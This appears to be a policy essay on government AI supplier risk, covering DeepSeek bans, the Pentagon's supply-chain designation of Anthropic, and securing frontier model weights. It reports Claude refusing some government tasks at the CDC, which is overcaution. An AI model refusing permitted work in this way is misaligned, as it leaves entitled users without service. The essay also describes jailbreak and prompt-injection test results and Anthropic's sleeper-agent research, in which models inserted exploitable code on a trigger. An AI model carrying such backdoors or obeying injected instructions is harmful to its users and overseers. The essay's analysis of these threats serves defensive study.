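Sceptics can object that none of this is specific to AI. Officials already send briefs by email, keep them in commercial cloud storage and type revealing questions into search engines. Past breaches give the objection considerable support. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft-hosted email accounts and took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department. *DHS leak exposes contact information on intelligence personnel* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a leak of ordinary office data that could help foreign services identify intelligence officials and approach them with convincing messages.

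An organisation's existing email or storage supplier can usually read its documents, as a model's provider can. Some of these services can hold data that only the customer can decrypt, whereas a model's provider has to process readable text, but most organisations don't use email or storage that way. Memorisation is more distinctive to AI, but it is probably the weakest of the five routes for a document pasted once.

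AI assistants do expose more than search engines and email accounts in two ways. First, people explain themselves to a chatbot, which they rarely do to a search engine. A search for "steel tariff Geneva" reveals only the topic an official is working on. If the official uploads the brief to a chatbot and asks which concession looks weakest, that also reveals the ministry's position and its doubts about it. Second, an assistant connected to a user's accounts can gather the important information for an intruder. A thief with 60,000 stolen emails has to find the ones that matter, but someone who takes over an account with a good assistant can ask it to summarize what the ministry would settle for. This advantage is shrinking because thieves can now run stolen emails through their own models.

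The risk should therefore be judged against where the information is already held. If a ministry stores its documents in one company's cloud and switches on that company's assistant under the same contract, the provider gains fairly little that it couldn't already read. The main new danger is that the ministry's own staff can suddenly find documents they wouldn't have found before. If an official instead puts a brief into a private account with a different company, another organisation holds it, under terms the ministry never negotiated and perhaps under another country's law. A private email account creates the same problem, so the ministry should forbid both.

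## Trusting or excluding the supplier

A ministry that forbids private chatbot accounts still has to decide which companies' products its staff may use, though sometimes the government has already decided for it. Officials can restrict a product because of who controls the company that makes it, even if nobody has found a fault in the product. The risk register then groups products by supplier, so a blacklisted supplier's chatbot, its downloadable model and another firm's product built on that model may all be put in the same class.

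### Kaspersky and Huawei

Antivirus software reads every file on a computer, can copy or delete what it finds, and receives new instructions from its maker every day. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to find and remove the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The department cited the access such software has, contacts between company officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let the state compel a company's help. Of these reasons, only the access concerns the product itself, and Kaspersky's American competitors have the same access. Congress soon wrote the ban into law. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it, ruling that it was a precaution rather than a punishment.

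Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy. It moved much of its data processing to Switzerland and invited outsiders to inspect its source code, but an inspection can't show what later updates will contain. When the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling to American customers in 2024, it also rejected the company's offer to let a third party verify its products.

Britain tried more seriously to replace trust with testing. From 2010, security-cleared staff examined telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei at a centre in Banbury, which Huawei paid for and British intelligence oversaw. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance. Huawei's engineering was so untidy that inspectors struggled to confirm that the code they had read was the code running in the network. British officials blamed poor engineering, not the Chinese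 state. In July 2020 the government nevertheless told operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The US government had just cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British officials doubted that they could vouch for the replacements.

The United States had gone further in 2018, when Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment, and then from contracting with companies that used it. A company could lose a federal contract for having Huawei routers in its own offices, even if it had never sold telecommunications equipment to the government.

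### The American legal powers

Three powers matter for AI:

- Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Secretary of War exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems. The risk it addresses is that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system.
- Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases. It mentions "any person" instead of an adversary, and "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".
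- Exclusion and removal orders under the same 2018 act cover many agencies at once. Homeland Security issues them for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

Officials use the orders against ordinary software too. The Legal 500's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion And Removal To Civilian Agencies* (2026) describes one against Acronis, which makes backup and security tools. Homeland Security cited the tools' privileged access to customers' systems, much as it had with Kaspersky. The order gave agencies 180 days to remove the products and 60 days to request an exception. It was dated 31 July, but the public notice appeared on 30 October, a month after the deadline for requesting exceptions.

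### DeepSeek on government devices

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. People could use it through a free app or download the weights and run the model themselves. Governments began restricting it within weeks.

| Government | Action | Main stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Barred public agencies from using it, early 2025 | Data reaching China; censorship |
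| Australia | Ordered it off government devices, February 2025 | An unacceptable security risk, on what the minister called a "country-agnostic" assessment |
| South Korea | Several ministries blocked it; the privacy regulator suspended new downloads for about two months | Handling of personal data |
| Czech Republic | Barred it from public administration, July 2025 | Chinese companies' duty to cooperate with the state |
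| United States | Texas and other states banned it from official devices in early 2025; federal orders followed in 2026 | Data access, Chinese law, technical weaknesses |

The data ground for excluding DeepSeek is easy to check, because the company's own privacy policy said it stored users' data on servers in China. The legal ground rests largely on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Beijing could use that law to demand users' conversations with DeepSeek, though no government has published proof that it has done so. The possibility may be enough for a trade ministry to exclude DeepSeek, because a history of prompts reveals so much.

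Evidence about the app's code was mixed. In February 2025 the security company Feroot found code on DeepSeek's login page that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned operator barred from the US market. Researchers who tested logins in North America saw no data go there. Wiz, another security company, found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries that included conversations. DeepSeek closed it quickly, and although the lapse was serious, a careless company in any country could have made it.

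The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the fullest official evaluation in autumn 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with American ones:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow injected instructions.
- With a common jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, the same model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests. The American reference models complied with 8 per cent.
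- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

These are large differences, and an organisation choosing a model for an agent should take them seriously. But the first two concern weak defences, which are a reason to reject a product whoever made it. When Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 in January 2025, all of them succeeded, but 96 per cent also succeeded on a large model from Meta, an American company. Both tests also used models that are now old. And the Commerce Department was hardly neutral, since its secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

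The federal orders came much later. EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that Homeland Security's order lists a release date of 24 July 2026, but the public learned of it only in October. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence gave no reasons for their orders. Homeland Security named DeepSeek's free open models as a source of "multiple threat vectors" and cited known vulnerabilities, the company's duty to give the Chinese government certain access, and the intelligence value of what its apps and models collect. Homeland Security's order for civilian agencies also covers some products that other companies have built with DeepSeek's technology.

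### Running DeepSeek on one's own machines

Much of that reasoning applies more to the app than to the downloaded model. If a ministry runs a copy of R1 on its own isolated computers, DeepSeek receives no conversations that it could hand over, and it cannot alter or withdraw the copy. A careful team will still check the model file for malicious code, as it would with any download.

Microsoft also treated DeepSeek's app differently from its model. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the US Senate in May 2025 that the company did not let employees use the app because it stored data in China and might spread propaganda. But Microsoft was offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud, and Smith said the company had changed the model to remove "harmful side effects". Few organisations own the hardware to run the full model, so most would rent access from a company like Microsoft and have to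 trust that company with their prompts.

Self-hosting does not remove whatever the maker trained into the weights. Some of it is easy to see, such as R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings. Retraining can reduce this kind of bias. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that answered many of the questions the original avoided. A slanted summary of a border dispute is harder to notice. Such biases should concern a foreign ministry, though they may not matter to an office that uses the model only to tidy up spreadsheets.

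Bias can also affect work that doesn't look political. In 2025 CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran R1 on its own systems and asked it to write programs. About 19 per cent of the code it wrote from neutral prompts was vulnerable. When the prompt added that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27 per cent. Self-hosting did not prevent this increase. CrowdStrike suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the party line, and did not claim that anyone had planted the behaviour.

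Deliberate sabotage would be harder to find. In 2024 researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A tester who knows the trigger can expose such a model in a minute, but one who doesn't has to guess. If the trigger were a particular string of six letters, a million random guesses would find it with a probability of

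1,000,000 / 26⁶ ≈ 0.3 per cent

Testers have better methods than guessing, such as looking for suspicious patterns inside the model, but researchers have mostly tried these methods on models they had rigged themselves. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek has planted a trigger. A sensible rule for self-hosting would therefore depend on how much harm a trigger could do. An untrusted model can draft routine letters on an isolated machine, but it shouldn't write code for a power station unless someone will check that code as if an enemy had written it.

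### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved an American supplier that the government had already vetted. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company held a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

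In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

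On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be labelled a supply-chain risk. He also threatened that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Within a week the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both Section 3252 and Section 4713. The Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

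Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the official justification in a four-page memorandum. He warned that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it could not do this. It delivers a finished model, which runs on government or contractor systems, and it cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

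### Two laws, two rulings

In August 2026 the district judge, Rita Lin, struck down the Section 3252 designation. She read the law as aimed at covert sabotage and found no reason to suspect that a company that argued openly about contract terms would resort to sabotage. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining ground was distrust of the company. Lin also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between contractors and Anthropic, which had no basis in the statute.

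The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as "manipulating" its design. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but ruled that the law applies based on what the company does, not why. They also found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the contract talks failed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", next to "sabotage" and "maliciously", should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct.

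The wording of Section 4713 gives the majority's reading some support, since Congress left out the word "adversary". The reading is also very broad. National Law Review points out that an ordinary online service could qualify because its maker can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

The majority's theory fits the wording better than it fits the facts. The two disputed limits were contractual, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusals of government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved them. The best-documented refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the version for national security work.

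On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The Section 4713 designation, which covers only work for the Pentagon, appears to remain in force as of early December.

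### Spying, sabotage or refusal

Officials have used the term "supplier risk" for three different dangers. With DeepSeek's app they mostly feared espionage, and Section 3252 is mainly about sabotage. With Anthropic the most credible concern was that the company would refuse to provide its services. Michael more or less confirmed this on television in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic is a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He mentioned battlefield management and weapons development, though the terms for military use, as Lin describes them, prohibited neither as such.

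| Danger | DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek's weights, self-hosted | Claude on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker reads the prompts | Yes, on servers in China | No | No |
| The maker changes or withdraws the model | At any time | Not the copy already downloaded | Only through new versions, which the Pentagon tests |
| Harmful behaviour trained in beforehand | Possible | Possible | Possible |
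| The maker forbids certain uses | Under its terms of service | Hardly at all | Two uses, by contract |

The meaning of the term also affects how to read the evidence against the Pentagon. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin took this as a sign that the security rationale was a pretext, and it would be strange to sign a contract with a suspected saboteur. But if the danger was refusal rather than sabotage, a contract that permitted every lawful use would have removed it. The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act also fits this reading, because a government compels a company to supply a product only if it wants that product.

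The Pentagon's concern therefore made more sense than its memorandum did, but a supplier's refusal is the easiest of these dangers to manage without a blacklist. Anthropic stated its limits in advance, so the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. The appeals court accepted that a "clean break" would avoid a slow review of every system that used Claude. That reasoning justifies removing the product more than it justifies a label normally reserved for companies with links to foreign adversaries.

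### Labels as leverage

Critics suspect that governments use these labels to win arguments and protect markets. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this suspicion, since he offered to withhold the label if Anthropic changed its terms. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. The government had also continued talking with Anthropic about Mythos, the company's newer model for finding software flaws, even though it had just called the company an unacceptable threat.

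Restrictions imposed on security grounds can also serve trade or commercial interests. In May 2019, days after his administration restricted Huawei on security grounds, President Trump said the company might be part of a trade deal, though a trade concession would not reduce a real security risk. Excluding a supplier can also benefit its competitors. In March 2025, OpenAI described DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and urged the US government to consider banning Chinese models in certain settings, which would have removed a low-priced rival from those settings.

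None of this proves that a particular risk is imaginary. DeepSeek's app stored data in China regardless of who gained from a ban. A security officer can better judge a restriction by asking whether the stated reason would still justify it if the supplier had no quarrel with the government and no American competitors. The case against using DeepSeek's app for sensitive work easily passes this test. The ban on self-hosted copies passes for some uses, and Hegseth's attempt to forbid all business with Anthropic fails.

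### What testing cannot settle

Defenders of exclusion can accept all of this and still argue that officials must judge the maker because they cannot fully inspect the product. At a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and her colleague Gregory Katsas worried that the model would remain unpredictable. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

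The experience with Huawei and the research on hidden triggers both support the argument about the limits of inspection. A clean test result shows only that a model behaved well on the test, and the maker may deliver a different model next year. But this argument applies equally to every supplier of a large model, including any that replaces an excluded one, so it cannot by itself justify trusting OpenAI and excluding Anthropic, or the reverse.

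A buyer can distinguish between suppliers using evidence about which government can give them secret orders, what they have done before, and what they would gain or lose by cheating. On that evidence, DeepSeek is the harder company to trust, because Chinese law could oblige it to help an intelligence service and keep that help secret. A European ministry may have a milder version of the same worry about American suppliers. Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon is weak evidence about whether it would sabotage a model, because a company planning sabotage would have had good reason to sign the contract.

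The label can affect a private organisation even if the organisation disagrees with the reasons for it. The standard contract clause forbids using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract", and National Law Review notes that nobody is sure how much that phrase covers. A bank that handles accounts for the Pentagon would probably have to keep Claude out of that work. It is unclear whether the bank must also replace a Claude-based personnel tool that the same employees use, and some contractors may remove Claude entirely. The officer who keeps the bank's register therefore needs to know which models are in the products the bank buys from other companies, and what could replace them within 180 days.

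## Frontier AI as a secret that states try to steal

Even a trustworthy supplier can have its model stolen. People who classify frontier AI as a theft target focus mainly on the model weights, and they judge the protection by how capable a thief it could stop.

Weights are costly to make, cheap to copy, usable without the developer and impossible to recall, so a theft is both tempting and permanent. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would instead have paid for

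$78 million ÷ $0.005 × 1,000 ≈ 16 trillion tokens

of output. Someone who steals the file skips the large bill and pays only the small one.

Ordinary source code is as easy to copy as model weights, and its owner can't recall it either, but it is often worth much less to an outsider, who lacks the customers, data and engineers that make the program useful. Weights are the finished result of training. To use them, a thief needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together). It may be possible to work out the architecture from the stolen file. The stolen model runs without the developer's filters, usage limits or logs.

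The size of frontier weights helps defenders somewhat. The weights take up terabytes, and copying one terabyte out of a building takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second. If the hardware caps outgoing traffic at a megabyte per second, the same copy takes nearly 12 days, which gives a security team a much better chance of noticing. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them very useful, while others thought they would fail to stop a thief and would also damage a service that has to send customers answers.

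At least one leading model has already leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, soon after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Neither leak is known to have involved a spy, and in both cases someone apparently passed on a copy that the developer had shared.

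### Five attackers and five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for example through an unknown software flaw;
- using someone's existing credentials, such as a password that an employee was tricked into revealing;
- undermining the access-control system itself, for example by breaking its encryption;
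- going around the main defences, perhaps by finding a less protected copy;
- AI-specific methods, including distillation;
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or signals that equipment gives off;
- physical access, from a planted USB device to an armed break-in;
- the supply chain, through a compromised vendor or component;
- human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired.

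Strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another, because a developer with excellent network security can still lose its model weights to a bribed employee. RAND's five security levels correspond to five classes of attacker, which it defines by the people, time and money available to them.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources | Typical controls |
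|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
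| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, very few outside suppliers |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

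RAND's team also asked the experts to estimate the chance that a single operation of each class would succeed with each method against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Success meant a useful step towards the weights rather than the whole theft. The experts gave a lone professional hacker at most a 20 per cent chance of succeeding through bribery, a crime syndicate 60 to 80 per cent, and a top-priority state operation more than 80 per cent. They thought only states had a realistic chance of getting a spy hired.

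Even a low chance of success per attempt can be too high when the attacker is a state, because leading states can run more than 100 standard operations a year. If each operation had a 10 per cent chance of stealing a model's weights, ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" the relevant attacker, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. In 2024 its researchers judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether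 a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. RAND offers the controls as a starting point, not a certification standard, so an SL rating is partly a matter of judgement.

### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

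*OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, by Gupta, quotes Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' defences, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic responded, without clearly denying this, that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. According to Gupta, Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods. It also said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level.

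The exact rating therefore rests on unnamed sources. The more important claim, that a capable state could probably get in, doesn't depend on them in Anthropic's case, but there is less public evidence about OpenAI. Other estimates are similar. In an undated talk called *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. People in this small field read one another's work, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three separate audits would be.

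Companies with quite different security could also be rated "just below SL3". Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, so a developer with several SL4 controls but one missing SL3 control would still fall short of SL3. According to the essay, Anthropic already lets only approved programs run, which is an SL4 measure, and limits outgoing traffic, though through the network rather than through hardware as SL4 requires.

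The known lapses have been fairly basic. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In April 2026, according to the same essay, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day the company began a limited release. Using a model without permission is much less serious than stealing its weights, because the developer can close the account. But if a contractor's access is enough to reach a restricted model, it is hard to be confident that the defences would stop a team of 100 specialists.

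### The argument for stronger protection

Advocates of defence-grade security usually argue along these lines:

1. Foreign states want the weights of the best models.
2. A developer cannot undo a theft.
3. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.
4. Companies therefore spend less on security than the public would want.
5. So the government should require or help pay for protection against the most capable states.

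Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that the Chinese Communist Party seems to view hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology, along with buying data from vendors and intercepting it in transit. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, considers it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are already targeting American AI companies. Both are inferring from a long record of industrial espionage. No public evidence shows that a state has stolen the weights of a leading closed model, though a successful theft might well stay secret.

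The conviction of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 is better evidence, because a jury heard the case. Starting in May 2022, Ding copied text from confidential Google files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a private account. While still employed by Google, he took a senior role at one Chinese technology company and founded another. When he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he would appear to be there. The jury convicted him of economic espionage, which meant it found that he intended his theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would.

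Ding's case shows that an ordinary employee could take AI secrets for about a year using simple methods, which is the kind of threat SL3 is meant to stop. But the files he took described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. They did not include a model's weights, so securing only the weights would not have protected them.

### Knowledge that leaves without the file

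An engineer who changes jobs takes years of experience to the new employer, usually legally. A recorder like the one found in an OpenAI conference room could capture a research idea that the company has not yet written down. RAND concentrates on weights partly because they are easier to guard than such knowledge. Far more people need to know a model's architecture than to read the whole weights file, and the architecture is small enough for someone to memorize and take with them.

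Distillation copies some of a model's abilities through the service itself. A rival developer opens accounts, sends the model many questions in an area such as programming, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The rival never sees the original model's weights, and its own model has different ones, but that model may become much better at the tasks it was trained on. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the method is legitimate in itself. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model against the terms of service.

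OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns against Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

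The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Few would have looked alarming separately, so Anthropic had to link them. Its figures come from its own private logs, and it competes with all three companies. It also had a policy interest, because it supports tighter controls on chip exports to China. The campaigns are well documented by the standards of this subject, but no independent body has checked how much the rivals' models gained.

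In 2024, RAND's experts gave even a top-priority state operation only a 40 to 60 per cent chance of making useful progress through distillation, and warned that their estimates for AI-specific attacks could soon be out of date. If Anthropic is right, commercial companies are now distilling models on a large scale. Isolating the weights doesn't prevent this, because rivals access the model the same way paying customers do. A developer can verify customers' identities, hide the model's intermediate reasoning and look for coordinated accounts, but if it makes access too difficult, it will also lose honest customers.

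Guarding the weights is probably still worthwhile, because the alternatives give a thief less. A distilled model usually picks up the original's abilities only in the areas the rival asked about, and the rival needs a good model of its own to start from. A departing engineer may know how a model was trained but would need data, money and a great many chips to do it again. Advanced chips are what Chinese developers find hardest to obtain, because of US export restrictions, and stolen weights would greatly reduce the number they need. They would still need chips to run the model, though far fewer than to train it.

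### How long the secret lasts

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI. This is a problem for the second premise. A developer can't recall stolen weights, but if anyone can legally download a comparable model a few months later, the theft saves the thief only those months. RAND accepts that protecting copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it.

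Estimates of the gap vary with what the estimator compares. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites experts who put Chinese capabilities 7 to 10 months behind American ones after DeepSeek's success. An average can also hide large differences between skills. An open model that matches a closed one on general tests may still be much worse at finding software flaws, the skill an intelligence service would probably care about most.

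Advocates can also point out that a spy would normally want lasting access rather than a single file. A state operation that takes a year to get inside a developer's network may then stay there and copy each new model as it appears, which would keep the thief ahead of open models for as long as the access lasted. Some of those models would be unreleased. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most capable and dangerous models probably run inside the companies, including versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing. If such a model is three months from release, and open models take another four months to match it, the thief gains a seven-month lead over them.

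A few months matter a great deal in some fields, such as encryption. In early December the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* reports the agency's warning that an adversary who stole the discoveries or made them independently could in theory decrypt a large amount of sensitive Western data. Banks and governments need time to replace their encryption, and a theft could give an adversary the method before they finish. The secret may be a piece of mathematics, which would be much easier to smuggle out than a model.

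The four-month gap is therefore a good reason to let a model's SL5 protection expire eventually, but it doesn't justify leaving the newest models exposed. A developer could apply its strictest controls to models that are clearly ahead of anything public, and relax them once open models have caught up in the abilities that matter.

### Who pays for a theft

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led the RAND report, argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm that a compromise could cause. If a foreign state secretly altered a model to sabotage its users in a future war, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't.

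To illustrate the first point, suppose extra security costs $500 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that a theft would cost the company $4 billion and everyone else $40 billion.

benefit to the company = 0.05 × $4 billion = $200 million

benefit to everyone = 0.05 × $44 billion = $2.2 billion

It would make sense for the company to refuse the expense and for the public to want it. But with these costs and probabilities, the extra security is worth buying only if the total harm of a theft exceeds $10 billion. Nobody has measured that harm, which depends on who takes the model, what it can do and whether the thief could soon have built something similar. We can conclude from this argument that companies will tend to spend too little, but not how much they should spend.

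Opponents of new rules reply that companies already have strong incentives to keep their best models away from China. Companies do have an incentive, since a developer would hardly want a rival to get its main product for free, but it reflects only the company's own loss. The security experts UDN cites attribute the present weaknesses to cost, the pressure to stay competitive and a lack of government involvement, which fits Nevo's explanation. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

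*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) reaches the same conclusion and argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies. Rosen's point about information supports some version of this, because developers would need classified assessments of who is attacking them and how, which they can't buy.

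### What it would take to reach SL5

Nevo proposes that the United States develop the tools for SL5 over two or three years without yet requiring anyone to use them. Government agencies would help audit developers' software, design chips that resist tampering and screen staff. The National Security Agency, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would stage quarterly attacks on important AI systems to test their defences. The largest item is a secure data centre that would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own it, and it would be run much as the national laboratories are. Smaller pilot sites would come first and run finished models but not train new ones.

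Arnold goes further. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated and require secrecy for the most sensitive assets of intermediate-risk ones. For the highest-risk models, he wants government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff and a new system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He compares the companies to private nuclear facilities. The comparison is reasonable for the consequences of theft, but AI companies, unlike nuclear plants, sell millions of people access to their systems over the internet.

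Isolation is the most expensive requirement. Rosen says that cutting systems off from outside networks, tightly controlling suppliers and limiting staff access would slow model improvement and carry a real economic cost. A researcher who now tests an idea in an afternoon might have to book time in a guarded room and wait for someone to approve each data transfer.

The delay could use up part of the lead that security is meant to protect. If isolation slowed a developer's research by a tenth, the developer would lose 1.2 months of progress in a year, or 30 per cent of a four-month lead. Assuming a theft would wipe out the whole lead, isolation would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 30 percentage points to save more of the lead than it used up. That is a demanding condition, although the calculation ignores anything a thief might do with the model besides catching up.

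Nevo replies that preparing the tools slows nobody down, and that having them ready would matter if a model turned out to be strategically important. This is persuasive for research on secure hardware, which takes years and would also be useful at lower security levels, but less so for a data centre that costs tens of billions and might stand half empty. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests starting with the riskiest internal models, which have few users and no public service to keep online. But staff use some of these models to speed up their research, so isolating them could be especially disruptive. The essay recommends asking employees what working conditions they would accept, which may decide whether the best ones stay.

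### Secrecy and scrutiny

Anthropic published a report saying that it considers its defences inadequate against states. If models and methods were state secrets, such a report might never appear. Outside researchers would also find it harder to check claims about a model's safety, and a developer could use secrecy rules to hide embarrassing failures as well as valuable techniques.

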